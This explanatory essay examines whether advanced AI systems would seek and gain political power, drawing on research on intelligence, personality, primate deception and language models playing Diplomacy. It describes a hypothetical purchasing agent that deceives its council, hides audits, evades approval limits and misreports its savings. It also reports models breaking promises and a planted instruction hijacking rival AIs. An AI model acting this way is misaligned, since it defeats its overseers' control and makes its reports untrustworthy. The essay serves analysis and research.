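# Whether Advanced AI Systems Would Be Strategic Political Actors

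## What would make an AI system a strategic political actor?

Politics is how a group makes decisions that bind all its members, such as who holds office and how a city spends its money. As AI systems take on more of the work of companies and governments, researchers disagree about whether these systems could become political actors with their own aims or would remain tools of the people who run them. Some expect highly capable systems to manoeuvre for power. Others think this confuses cleverness with political ability, or assumes machines have a desire for rank that only evolved animals have. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "power", "intelligence" and "goal" each have more than one meaning.

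A strategic political actor is an agent that chooses its actions based on how it expects others to respond, in order to gain, keep or use power over collective decisions. A chess program does not qualify because, although it anticipates its opponent's replies, the game does not affect any collective decision. A thermostat in a parliament building does not qualify either, because it affects the members without anticipating their responses. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including through other people's obedience, trust or dependence. Political power is exercised mostly through other people, as when a mayor has city workers clear snow from the streets. Political skill is the ability to persuade, bargain, build coalitions, conceal intentions and win authority.

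### How developers make an AI agent

Most of the systems in dispute are built around language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make them. In pre-training, a network processes an immense amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections after each mistake. In post-training, developers refine the model, in part by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others to make the rewarded kind more likely. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers then add software called scaffolding, which gives the model memory, a web browser and other tools, and lets it plan, act, look at the result and plan again. This makes it an AI agent, a system that pursues an objective over many steps and acts through tools as well as answers.

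Developers cannot fully predict which tendencies this process will produce. An AI system is misaligned when it has goals or tendencies that its developers did not intend and would not want. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

### Skill, motive and opportunity

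An AI system becomes a strategic political actor if it has the political skill to win power, a motive to use that skill, and the opportunity to use it from a position where its actions can affect collective decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three similar factors in how people might lose control of AI systems: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment. It describes that environment by the importance of the systems the AI deals with, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it has permission to take.

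Suppose a city uses an AI agent to keep its schools, clinics and road crews supplied at the lowest cost. The agent collects bids, bargains with suppliers by email and drafts contracts for a council committee to approve. This work is routine but political, because it affects which firms get the city's money and whose roads get repaired first. The agent's skill would include working out what each councillor needs and writing memos that win votes. Its motive would be any reason to prefer outcomes in which its own authority grows. It would have opportunity if it could sign contracts alone, or if the committee knew only what it reported. Any of the three can be present or absent regardless of the others.

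| Skill | Motive | Opportunity | What happens in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | The agent is a clerk. It fills in orders, and its errors are ordinary errors. |
| yes | no | no | It drafts excellent memos on request and has neither a reason nor a way to use them for itself. |
| no | yes | no | It keeps asking for a higher spending limit, clumsily, and the committee keeps refusing. |
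| no | no | yes | It signs large contracts that nobody checks. Suppliers discover its blind spots and profit from them. |
| yes | yes | no | It could win over the council, but two officials check everything and it sees only price lists. Nothing happens yet. |
| yes | no | yes | It could take over the budget and keeps to its task. The city depends on its lack of a motive. |
| no | yes | yes | It splits a big contract into small ones to stay under the approval limit. An auditor notices within a week. |
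| yes | yes | yes | It steers contracts to the districts of wavering councillors and reports only its savings. The council votes to double its signing limit. |

Only the agent in the last row is a strategic political actor, but several of the others would look the same to the council. A skilled agent with no motive and a skilled agent with a motive but no opportunity to act on it both turn in good work on time, so researchers who want to detect a motive have to build situations in which power appears to be within reach. Holding power also doesn't prove that a system sought it. An agent that signs every contract in the city has a great deal of power, even if it has that job only because the committee wanted fewer meetings and delegated it.

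The three conditions also affect one another over time. A skilled agent can persuade people to put it in a better position, and a reliable one may receive wider permissions without asking.

### Goals, sums and tendencies

A motive can be a final goal, which an agent values for its own sake, or an instrumental goal, which it values only because it helps achieve another goal. Power is a final goal for a politician who enjoys ruling, but an instrumental goal for one who runs for office only to get a hospital built and wouldn't run if it were being built anyway. The drive to dominate, found in many social animals, is a final goal because it is a desire for rank or control for its own sake.

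Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep more power than the assigned task requires or permits, and it can come from either kind of goal. The purchasing agent seeks power if it hides an unfavourable audit to keep its signing rights, but not if it bargains hard for a discount. These terms do not imply that a system has an inner life, since having a goal here means only that the system steers towards certain outcomes.

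Whether an instrumental goal leads to action depends on what else is at stake. The standard way to weigh this is expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the purchasing agent values only on-time deliveries, and ordinary work gets 90 per cent of them there on time, which is worth 90 points. If it deceived the committee and took over the approvals, 98 per cent would arrive on time, but if the committee caught it and switched it off, only 20 per cent would. With a probability *p* of success, deception has an expected utility of 98*p* + 20(1 − *p*), which exceeds 90 only when *p* is above roughly 0.9. An agent that doesn't value power for its own sake would therefore still deceive the committee if it had a 95 per cent chance of success, but not if it had an 80 per cent chance.

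In a 2025 essay on the conditions for AI power-seeking, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes the same kind of comparison for an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50 percent chance of getting away with about 10 million dollars, but would then have to live on the run. Her choice depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she dreads getting caught. An aversion to lying can be enough to rule out the attempt. If the purchasing agent's aversion to deception lowered the value of success by 10 points, success would be worth 88, less than honest work, and no odds would be good enough. Carlsmith adds that an agent must care about results far enough ahead to have time to acquire power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to benefit from stolen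 computing power.

People who test AI systems also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has the choice. In discussing the risk of losing control, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes propensities as how often and why AI systems use the capabilities that undermine control. One misleading memo written on request shows that the purchasing agent can write one. To learn its propensity, the city would have to observe what the agent writes on many occasions when a misleading memo would be to the agent's advantage.

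Capabilities and propensities also call for different measurements. More capability does not normally hurt performance, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. A buyer, for example, can take too many risks or too few. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each test question a lower and an upper bound, and modelled a system as likely to succeed when its propensity lies between them. They found that adding propensities to capabilities improved predictions of performance. For example, the tendency to answer without the necessary information helped predict performance on tests where half the questions could not be answered from the passage supplied.

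Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, wrote scales for 28 propensities, three of which bear on politics. Need for power is a tendency to seek personal impact or control. Power as a value is a tendency to treat status and control over people or resources as desirable ends. Machiavellianism is, roughly, a readiness to manipulate. Psychologists distinguish between needing power and valuing it in people, and Romero and colleagues leave open whether the distinction holds for machines. None of these scales measures political skill, which even a highly Machiavellian person can lack.

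### Two meanings of intelligence

Much of the argument about AI and power is about whether greater intelligence brings greater power. The answer depends on the definition of intelligence, and two definitions are common.

The broad definition of intelligence comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they gathered some 70 definitions and condensed their common features into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) formalizes this as an agent's expected reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks the informal version among the closest things researchers have to a consensus definition.

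The narrow meaning of intelligence is skill at abstract problems, such as those in examinations and mathematics competitions. This meaning is closer than the broad one to everyday usage and to a psychologists' definition that Legg and Hutter quote in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*: a general mental capability to reason, plan and solve problems.

The broad definition of intelligence is nearly the same as the definition of power. Intelligence in this sense is the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and power is the ability to bring about many outcomes. Anyone who uses the broad definition to conclude that a more intelligent AI would be more powerful has learned nothing about AI, because the conclusion was already in the definition.

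Two online essays point out that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals fails to separate it from resources. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* gives the example of a ten-billion-dollar gift from Bill Gates, which would greatly improve anyone's ability to achieve goals without making them smarter. It proposes dividing an agent's success by the resources it used. A forum post, *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, raises the same problem with a billion dollars, and also with charisma and powerful friends. One reader replied that the formal measure already excludes money, because money belongs to the environment and not to the agent. The poster answered that charisma seems to belong to the person as much as reasoning does.

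Defining intelligence as success relative to resources excludes inherited wealth but still counts charm and a feel for coalitions, which matter in politics. A demagogue who rises from nothing scores very high on this definition, however he would do in an exam. The claim that intelligence brings power is therefore testable only if intelligence means something narrower, such as skill at mathematics, science and programming. It is then an empirical question whether systems that get better at these subjects also get better at winning people over.

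Defining "power" can cause the same problem. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's warning that if power means being able to pursue one's own ends effectively, then it is useful by definition, and its usefulness is of no interest. Tarsney avoids this by defining power without reference to the agent's ends. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes, regardless of which it prefers.

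### Three positions and what each predicts

The dispute has three main positions. One is about skill and the other two are about motive, so a person can consistently hold more than one.

The position about skill is that political success depends on a special cunning that abstract reasoning does not supply, and on the trust and authority that other people grant. A system could therefore transform physics and still be a poor politician. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the growth of AI capability from the growth of AI power, and think people can prevent the first from leading to the second. They also forecast that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If the position about skill is right, progress in mathematics and programming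 should bring little progress in persuasion, bargaining or deception. It would be strong evidence against the position if models trained mostly on technical work also turned out to be strong negotiators.

A second view holds that the urge to dominate is a product of evolution. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in *Scientific American* in 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence helps a system reach its goals but does not supply them, and that machines had no need to develop a survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection. As *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on evolution and AI, summarises the optimists' case, people might have reason to fear an evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy, but not one they made themselves. If this view is right, AI systems will stay under human command however capable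 they become, and any that seek power will do so because someone gave them that aim. Power-seeking by systems that nobody had directed to seek it would count against this view.

The remaining position is that power is useful for nearly any goal, so an AI could seek it without any urge to dominate. The general form of this idea is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. Its best-known proponents are Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies it to agents much more intelligent than people, which he thinks would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans if their objectives were faulty. If this position is right, agents with unrelated tasks would seek power, and would do so more as they planned further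 ahead and their chances of success improved. They would also give up power once it stopped helping with their tasks, whereas an agent with a drive to dominate would try to keep it. Evidence against the position would be capable agents repeatedly passing up power that was useful, safe to take and compatible with their other goals.

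## Does greater intelligence bring skill at gaining power?

If intelligence means skill at mathematics, science and programming, the claim that it brings power can be tested. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, thinks the state of the world already counts against the claim, since physicists do not run countries. He suspects that this kind of intelligence predicts extreme power less well than height does, though he gives no figures.

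In Patel's account, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work with you. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and that government gives the president a great deal of authority. Patel thinks strategy games have misled people about this. Go and Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances, reward little besides strategic reasoning. But every Diplomacy player starts in command of a country, and in real politics most of the work is getting into that position.

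Developers are now making AI systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel sees little connection between getting better at those tasks and gaining power. He accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have the skills and drives of a successful politician. But he doesn't expect AI systems to develop those traits as a by-product of getting better at science and engineering.

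Intelligence may also benefit groups more than the individuals who have it. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who writes that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the nation does. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to beat their rivals through ordinary competition, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everybody.

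Patel conflates skill with opportunity. Authority that others have already granted is part of an agent's opportunity, but getting them to grant it takes skill. The city's purchasing agent can sign contracts because the council lets it, but that doesn't show how well it could argue for a higher limit. Even if Patel is right that power rests on trust, it remains an open question whether intelligence helps to win trust.

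### Why the cleverest people might not be in charge

One of Patel's readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. The reader argued that charisma, risk tolerance and a desire for power also matter, so powerful people will not be the most intelligent even if intelligence helps a lot in gaining power.

Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose political success depends on the sum of five equally weighted, uncorrelated traits, say intelligence, charm, ambition, stamina and nerve. The most successful one in a thousand people would then average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on each trait. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. About one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the mean.) The most intelligent one in a thousand would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, but fewer than one in twenty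 of them would be among the most successful. Fairly clever people would run the country and most geniuses would work elsewhere, even though intelligence mattered as much as charm. Patel's remark about physicists is therefore as consistent with intelligence helping in politics as with it being useless.

One reader of the essay doubted that more intelligence would help at all, and bet that ten extra IQ points would have made Donald Trump worse at winning power because a speaker who pauses to think looks weak on television.

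Other readers replied that AI systems differ from people in relevant ways. One argued that a single AI is already a collective because it can copy itself, transfer its memories and share its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. AI systems can also communicate more easily with each other than with people. Another reader, replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that in human societies one person rarely has both a physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people. Someone has to combine the two, and power tends to go to whoever does. An AI trained on the right data might have both, and thousands of its copies might pursue the same goals.

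The copies would solve the problem of coordinating with one another, which takes up much of human organisations' time, but they would still need the consent of others. Even if ten thousand copies of the purchasing agent trusted one another completely, they would need the council's signature.

Another reply is that an AI can talk to everyone individually, all the time. One reader compared this to an election in which only one candidate could speak to every voter. A human candidate who spent ten minutes with each of 100,000 voters would need about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Ten thousand copies of an AI could finish in 100 minutes. Human politicians have never had that advantage, so their careers are a poor guide to how much it would help. That depends on how persuasive the conversations are, and on whether voters keep listening after they learn that a machine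 is calling all of them.

### Problems that are too easy or too hard

In February 2023 the political commentator Richard Hanania argued in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* that for most problems extra intelligence soon stops helping, a doubt that would apply even to an AI with every advantage. He called himself a complete novice on AI and put little confidence in his argument. The title refers to the Chinese Communist Party and to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world to make more of them.

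Some problems are too easy or too hard for more intelligence to help. Once a person understands that five times five is twenty-five, more intelligence adds nothing. Someone with an IQ of 120 will probably have more sensible ideas about how the United States could bring democracy to China than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania isn't sure that an IQ of 160 would improve on 120. He also says that no amount of intelligence would get Xi Jinping to resign and take up American football.

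On this view, politics is one of the hard problems because so many people interact. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so six people form 15 pairs and an assembly of 60 forms 1,770, not counting factions. Computers mastered chess by playing simulated games, which worked because a simulated game of chess is the same as a real one. An AI practising to take over a country would need a simulated country, and Hanania thinks it could check the simulation only if it already controlled the real country.

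He also considers an AI that has no overall plan but waits for opportunities and outsmarts each opponent it meets. Its opponents would get tougher at every step. An AI that can manipulate a few engineers may not be able to take over a state, and the longer it took to gain power, the more time people and rival AIs would have to respond. An AI intelligent enough to see all this might settle for making its company more efficient.

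The problem with this argument is that politics is a contest. A negotiator only has to understand the other side a little better than it understands her, not predict world output in 2250. The online essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”* gives the example of someone trying to persuade a dog to give up its bone, where a large advantage in intelligence seems to bring little. One reader replied that he was clearly better at this than another dog would be, since he could distract the animal.

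An agent also does not need to control a city to learn from it. A purchasing agent that bargains with a thousand suppliers can try two wordings of the same offer and keep the one that works better. Hanania's objection is more convincing for rare events such as coups, because nobody can attempt one a thousand times.

Hanania published an email discussion with the psychologist Steven Pinker that his essay had prompted. Hanania suggested that disputes over the *g* factor had primed people to imagine intelligence as a single scale that runs across species and on to machines. The *g* factor is a statistical summary of the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. It compares people with one another, and it is far from obvious that a fly or a computer belongs on the same scale. Pinker complained that those who fear AI imagine an omniscient, omnipotent intelligence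 that can bring about any outcome instantly. He thought they reached their conclusions by piling one dubious assumption on another and ignoring the countless nuisances of the human and physical world. One reader replied that these are reasons to be unconvinced that AI is dangerous, but they don't show that it is safe.

Pinker's complaint counts against the claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. It is weaker against the claim that an AI could regularly out-negotiate a town council, because that would not require anything close to omnipotence.

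### Conscript tests and Swedish politicians

Sweden has unusually good data on politicians' intelligence. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked the country's election records from 1982 to 2010, which list more than 200,000 candidates, to the armed forces' test scores for conscripts. The scores used were those of men born from 1951 to 1980, about 90 per cent of whom went through enlistment. Most took the tests at 18, before holding office could have affected their scores, and they had a reason to try, because good results led to more rewarding postings.

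Each man took a written reasoning test with verbal, numerical, spatial and technical questions, and received a cognitive score from 1 to 9. A psychologist also interviewed those who scored 5 or more and gave them a leadership score on the same scale, based on their social maturity, psychological energy, intensity and emotional stability.

Averaged over six elections, cognitive scores rose with political rank. Men in general scored 5.1, candidates who failed to win a council seat 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament about 0.84. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of parliament outscored roughly four men in five.

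Family advantage explains only part of the councillors' higher scores. They outscored their own brothers by 70 per cent as much as they outscored the population. Parties seem to do some of the selecting, since they put abler candidates at the top of their lists, especially where elections were close.

So abstract ability is related to political success, at least in Sweden. But Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with members of other elite occupations and found that politicians were not the cleverest people in the country. The averages in this comparison are for 2011 alone, so the figures for politicians differ slightly from those above.

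| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Political scientists at universities | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Economists at universities | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

The academics fit Patel's description. They scored higher than the politicians on the written test but had among the lowest leadership scores of any elite group. Political scientists, who study power, scored no higher for leadership than the average town councillor.

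The doctors had about the same leadership scores as members of parliament and much higher cognitive scores, yet they were practising medicine, presumably because most of them preferred it. Who holds office depends on who wants it, so a shortage of geniuses in parliament may reflect motive as much as skill. People also seem to want office for more than the pay. Councillors in local parties that had almost no chance of winning a full-time post still scored well above their neighbours, and Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that they must have had other strong motives.

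The leadership score is a rough stand-in for political skill. It was meant to identify future officers, and nobody tested the conscripts on bargaining or building a coalition. The psychologist had also seen each man's cognitive result before the interview, which may have made the two scores more similar. Women do not appear in these comparisons because the draft applied only to men. In Sweden, a political career begins inside a party, where members compete by producing good arguments and policy proposals, which may reward reasoning more than a political career under a dictator would.

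### Manipulative people at work

Perhaps power comes from cunning, which an intelligence test would not measure. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities ... do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, followed students from American universities into their careers to find out whether ruthlessness helps people gain power. In personality research, disagreeable people are those who tend to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, and they are more inclined than others to deceive and manipulate.

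In the first study, 457 people who had taken a personality test as students reported how much power they had at work an average of 14 years later. They rated their influence over decisions and control over subordinates, and gave their rank. Those who had been disagreeable as students had about as much power as the others. This was true for both men and women, and in both combative and friendly workplaces. Extraverts, who are sociable and assertive, did gain more power. Anderson and colleagues also had university grades for 317 of the participants, and good grades did not predict power.

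The second study, of 214 other former students, again covered about 14 years and had the same result. This time 540 coworkers rated the participants' power and described how they behaved. Four kinds of behaviour went with having more power:

| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power |
|---|---|
| Building alliances with influential people and similar political behaviour | 0.49 |
| Competence at the job | 0.45 |
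| Generosity and care for others | 0.36 |
| Intimidation and aggression | 0.21 |

Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which helped them, but were less generous, which hurt them. The two effects cancelled out. In Medical Xpress' *Being a selfish jerk doesn't get you ahead, research finds* (2020), Anderson suggested that disagreeable politicians might likewise find it harder to keep the alliances they need.

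The same coworkers judged both a person's power and the person's behaviour, so some of them may have wrongly credited powerful colleagues with virtues. The studies also cover only how people gain power, not how they keep it. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that people gain power mainly by scheming, because alliances and competence correlated with power more than twice as strongly as intimidation did.

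Despite these findings, a manipulative AI could do better than an honest one. The people in these studies were disagreeable by temperament and behaved that way in every meeting. An agent that chose its manner strategically could be generous to the councillors whose votes it needed and threaten only the suppliers who had nowhere else to go. It would then get the benefits of both generosity and intimidation while avoiding most of the drawbacks. A few people can presumably do this too, but a test for general disagreeableness would not identify them.

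### Deception and brain size in primates

Whether political skill is separate from general intelligence is also a question about evolution. In *Chimpanzee Politics* (1982), the primatologist Frans de Waal described a zoo colony in Arnhem where males rose in rank through alliances as well as strength. One old male who had lost the top position regained much of his influence by helping a younger male overthrow the new leader. *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988), edited by Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten, argued that the demands of group life had shaped primate minds more than those of finding food or using tools.

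*Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On* (Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell, 2018) explains that this "Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis" has more than one version. A complicated social life might favour greater general intelligence, or it might favour better social understanding in particular. The difference matters a good deal for AI, because a system that gets better at engineering may also get better at intrigue if a single general ability lies behind both tool use and intrigue, whereas training on code could leave social understanding untouched if it is a separate ability. Hopper and colleagues note that researchers have done little to test the version about social understanding.

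Despite its name, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis covers cooperation as well as trickery. Low-ranking capuchin monkeys give false alarm calls to scatter their companions and get the food, but chimpanzees call to tell others about food. At a sanctuary in Zambia, researchers installed a juice fountain three metres from the buttons that worked it, too far for one animal to press and drink at the same time. A 24-year-old male named Bobby made two young chimpanzees press the buttons while he drank.

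In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004), Byrne and Nadia Corp looked for a link between deception and the size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which handles abstract associations. They used reports of deception that expert observers had collected over years of fieldwork. The science writer Carl Zimmer reported in *Machiavellian Monkeys* (2004) that among 18 species from all the major branches of the primates, those with a larger neocortex deceived one another more.

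A later analysis weakened that evidence that brainpower brings political skill. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) assembled data on 24 species and scored each for cooperation, giving one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. They also allowed for how much researchers had studied each species. The more cooperative species deceived more, and neocortex size no longer had a significant effect. They urge caution because almost all the reports of deception are anecdotes.

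They also built a mathematical model of why cooperation might breed deceit. An animal can help a partner at a cost *c* to itself, which gives the partner a benefit *b*. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help in return. Deceivers never help, and pay a cost *d* to hide the fact. Cooperators fail to recognise a deceiver with probability *q*, and even when they recognise a cheat they mistakenly help it a fraction *s* of the time. They therefore help deceivers in a fraction *q* + *s* − *qs* of encounters. A lone deceiver among cooperators does better than they do if

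*b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d* > *b* − *c*.

If *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, cooperators earn 1 from each other. If they miss 80 per cent of deceivers, a deceiver earns 1.26 − *d*, where *d* is the payoff it loses by hiding, and deceivers will spread as long as *d* is below 0.26. If cooperators miss only half, a deceiver earns 0.9 − *d*, and deceivers cannot spread even if *d* is zero. A deceiver's success therefore depends as much on how vigilant others are as on its own talent. The model also implies that deceivers who replace all the cooperators will die out, because open cheats contribute just as little and lose nothing by hiding. Deceit can last only if cooperators get better at spotting it as it becomes more common.

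Other researchers have questioned whether group life made primate brains large. In 2017, Alex DeCasien's team found that diet predicted relative brain size better than sociality did, according to Hopper and colleagues. *Why big brains?*, a comparison of statistical models, also gives diet the most prominent role, with some support for social life. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) compared 128 species in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. They found that more complex social systems went with larger brains and leaf-eating went with smaller ones, perhaps because digesting leaves takes energy that a brain could use. Group size, a common measure of social complexity, had a slightly negative effect.

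The findings about diet are evidence against the idea that politics made primates intelligent, but they are consistent with the idea that intelligence makes primates better at politics, and may even support it. If ancestral primates evolved large brains to find fruit and their descendants used those brains to plot against each other, then an ability that evolved for a technical problem turned out to be useful for a social one. Something similar would have to happen for an AI trained mainly on code to become skilled at gaining power.

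### Minds outside the human range

People differ much less in intelligence from one another than from chimpanzees, and a strong effect can produce only a weak correlation when measured over a narrow range. Anderson and colleagues note that their participants had all attended selective universities, so competence may matter more for power than their studies could detect. The Swedish study covers nearly the whole range of intelligence among young men, but that range is still small compared with the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

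In the example of the five traits, the prediction for an AI depends on how the traits combine at levels beyond those in the data. An agent might be ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence and average in charm, ambition, stamina and nerve. If the traits simply add up, it would outscore all but about one person in 250,000. If they multiply, someone whom nobody trusts gains no power however clever they are, so the agent's success depends on whether people trust a machine at all. Data on people cannot show which rule is right for an AI, because no human politician is ten standard deviations from the average in any trait, and within the human range the two rules would give similar predictions.

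Different abilities also tend to go together in people. Among Swedish men, the correlation between cognitive and leadership scores was 0.34, which reflects how people grow up and how the army tested them. AI systems develop differently. The correlation could be weaker in a system trained mostly on code, or stronger in a language model, since much of the writing it learns from is by people trying to persuade each other.

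Human political careers are much better evidence of what people reward than of what kind of mind could provide it. An AI that sought power through voters, councillors and suppliers would have to win over the same people who respond to human politicians. If they give power to those who build alliances, do good work and treat others generously, the AI would have to do these things or convincingly appear to.

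Greater intelligence may also bring power with little need for political skill. Humans came to control the fate of chimpanzees through tools, weapons and organisations that no chimpanzee could understand, not by winning rank in chimpanzee groups. One of Hanania's readers argued similarly that a vastly more intelligent AI could make scientific discoveries and capture humanity by brute force, for instance with an engineered disease, and would not need subtle manipulation. Patel would then be right to distinguish scientific from political ability, but the distinction would offer little reassurance. However, an AI without a body would need laboratories, materials and money to use such a discovery. As long as people control these, it would have to persuade or deceive some of those people, or find a way around them. Researchers can measure directly how good AI systems are at this, without extrapolating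 from human politicians or monkeys.

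## How well can AI systems persuade, bargain and deceive?

Researchers have long used the board game Diplomacy to test AI systems for political skill. Seven players each command a European power and compete for 34 supply centres, and a player needs 18 to win. The players talk in private before each move, then all submit their orders at once, and no rule requires them to keep their promises. Meta's Cicero, which was trained on records of human games, combined a language model with a separate planning program. In 2022 it played the full game at a human level. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan's team later attributed its success mainly to better strategy and much less to its communication with other players.

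### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) wrote software that describes the board to a model in words, lists its legal moves and lets it send messages to the other powers. The model also keeps a private diary and rates every rival on a scale from enemy to ally.

Each model tested played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model called Devstral-Small. Bigger models generally did better. Scores also rose with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers (correlation 0.65). General ability therefore seems to help in this kind of politics, but it is unclear how much it helps through talking, because scores also depend on moving armies well.

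Duffy and colleagues also checked whether four models kept their promises when playing France, in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and a second compared them with the orders France gave next. The table gives the percentage of promises that each model broke.

| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support another player's units |
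|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 10 | 60 | 66 |
| Qwen3 | 34 | 25 | 62 | 74 |
| Mistral-Small | 29 | 23 | 78 | 76 |
| Kimi-K2 | 49 | 30 | 62 | 72 |

Each of the four models broke 60 to 78 per cent of its promises of support or joint attack, but kept most of its promises to leave others alone. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models had some understanding of which promises would most limit their freedom.

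Mistakes in play would produce much the same pattern. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it must give a correct order on the next move. The second copy of GPT-4o counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, and support orders were wrong especially often. Some of the betrayals were probably mistakes, but the figures don't show how many.

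The games also covered a narrow range of conditions. Duffy and colleagues had the tested models play only as France, stopped play in the game year 1925, and allowed three rounds of talks before each move. The opponents were mostly weak models.

In a separate test, a model played Turkey, which all six rivals regarded as an enemy. It had one negotiation phase to improve relations, using a method the researchers had chosen. Lies and sincere apologies won over more rivals than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness did. A fake administrator's command, which ordered the recipient to reply "Yes, my liege", shifted allegiances more than twice as far as the most effective of these methods.

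Mistral-Small played all the rivals, so the result may reflect that one model's susceptibility more than any model's eloquence. But it does point to a skill that human politicians have never needed, which is planting instructions that another AI will follow. If the city's suppliers also used AI agents to bargain, the purchasing agent might gain more from a planted instruction than from a good argument.

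Good relations can also hurt a player's results. OpenAI's o3 stayed friendly with its rivals even as its army grew, though a growing army usually worsens relations. When Duffy and colleagues banned talking, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, but when they allowed it, o3's lead was only 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies.

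### How human and AI negotiators differ

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) compared how models and people negotiate. They started with thousands of games between people on a Diplomacy website and had a language model label the messages for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, reasoning, building rapport and apologising.

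Players who used any of the eight tactics in a given year tended to gain more supply centres that year. The link was strongest for discussing moves (a correlation of 0.24) and for rapport (0.20). These correlations are modest, and a player who is already doing well may have more to talk about. But when Li and colleagues compared players with the same number of centres, eventual winners still used the tactics more than losers did.

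They then took 1,000 of the human negotiations and asked three small models to reply to the last message in each. All three offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. The model furthest from the human style had been trained with a focus on reasoning in mathematics and code.

That fits Patel's view that technical training does little for political skill, but the evidence is weak because it concerns one small model writing single replies, and nobody checked whether a less human style loses games. The gap was also fairly easy to narrow. After Li and colleagues trained the models further on 18,420 messages from people who had been gaining ground, all three moved closer to the human mix of tactics.

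### Bluffing in a simulated nuclear crisis

In Diplomacy it is hard to tell a lie from a change of plan or a mistake. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) made the difference easier to see by asking each player for a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

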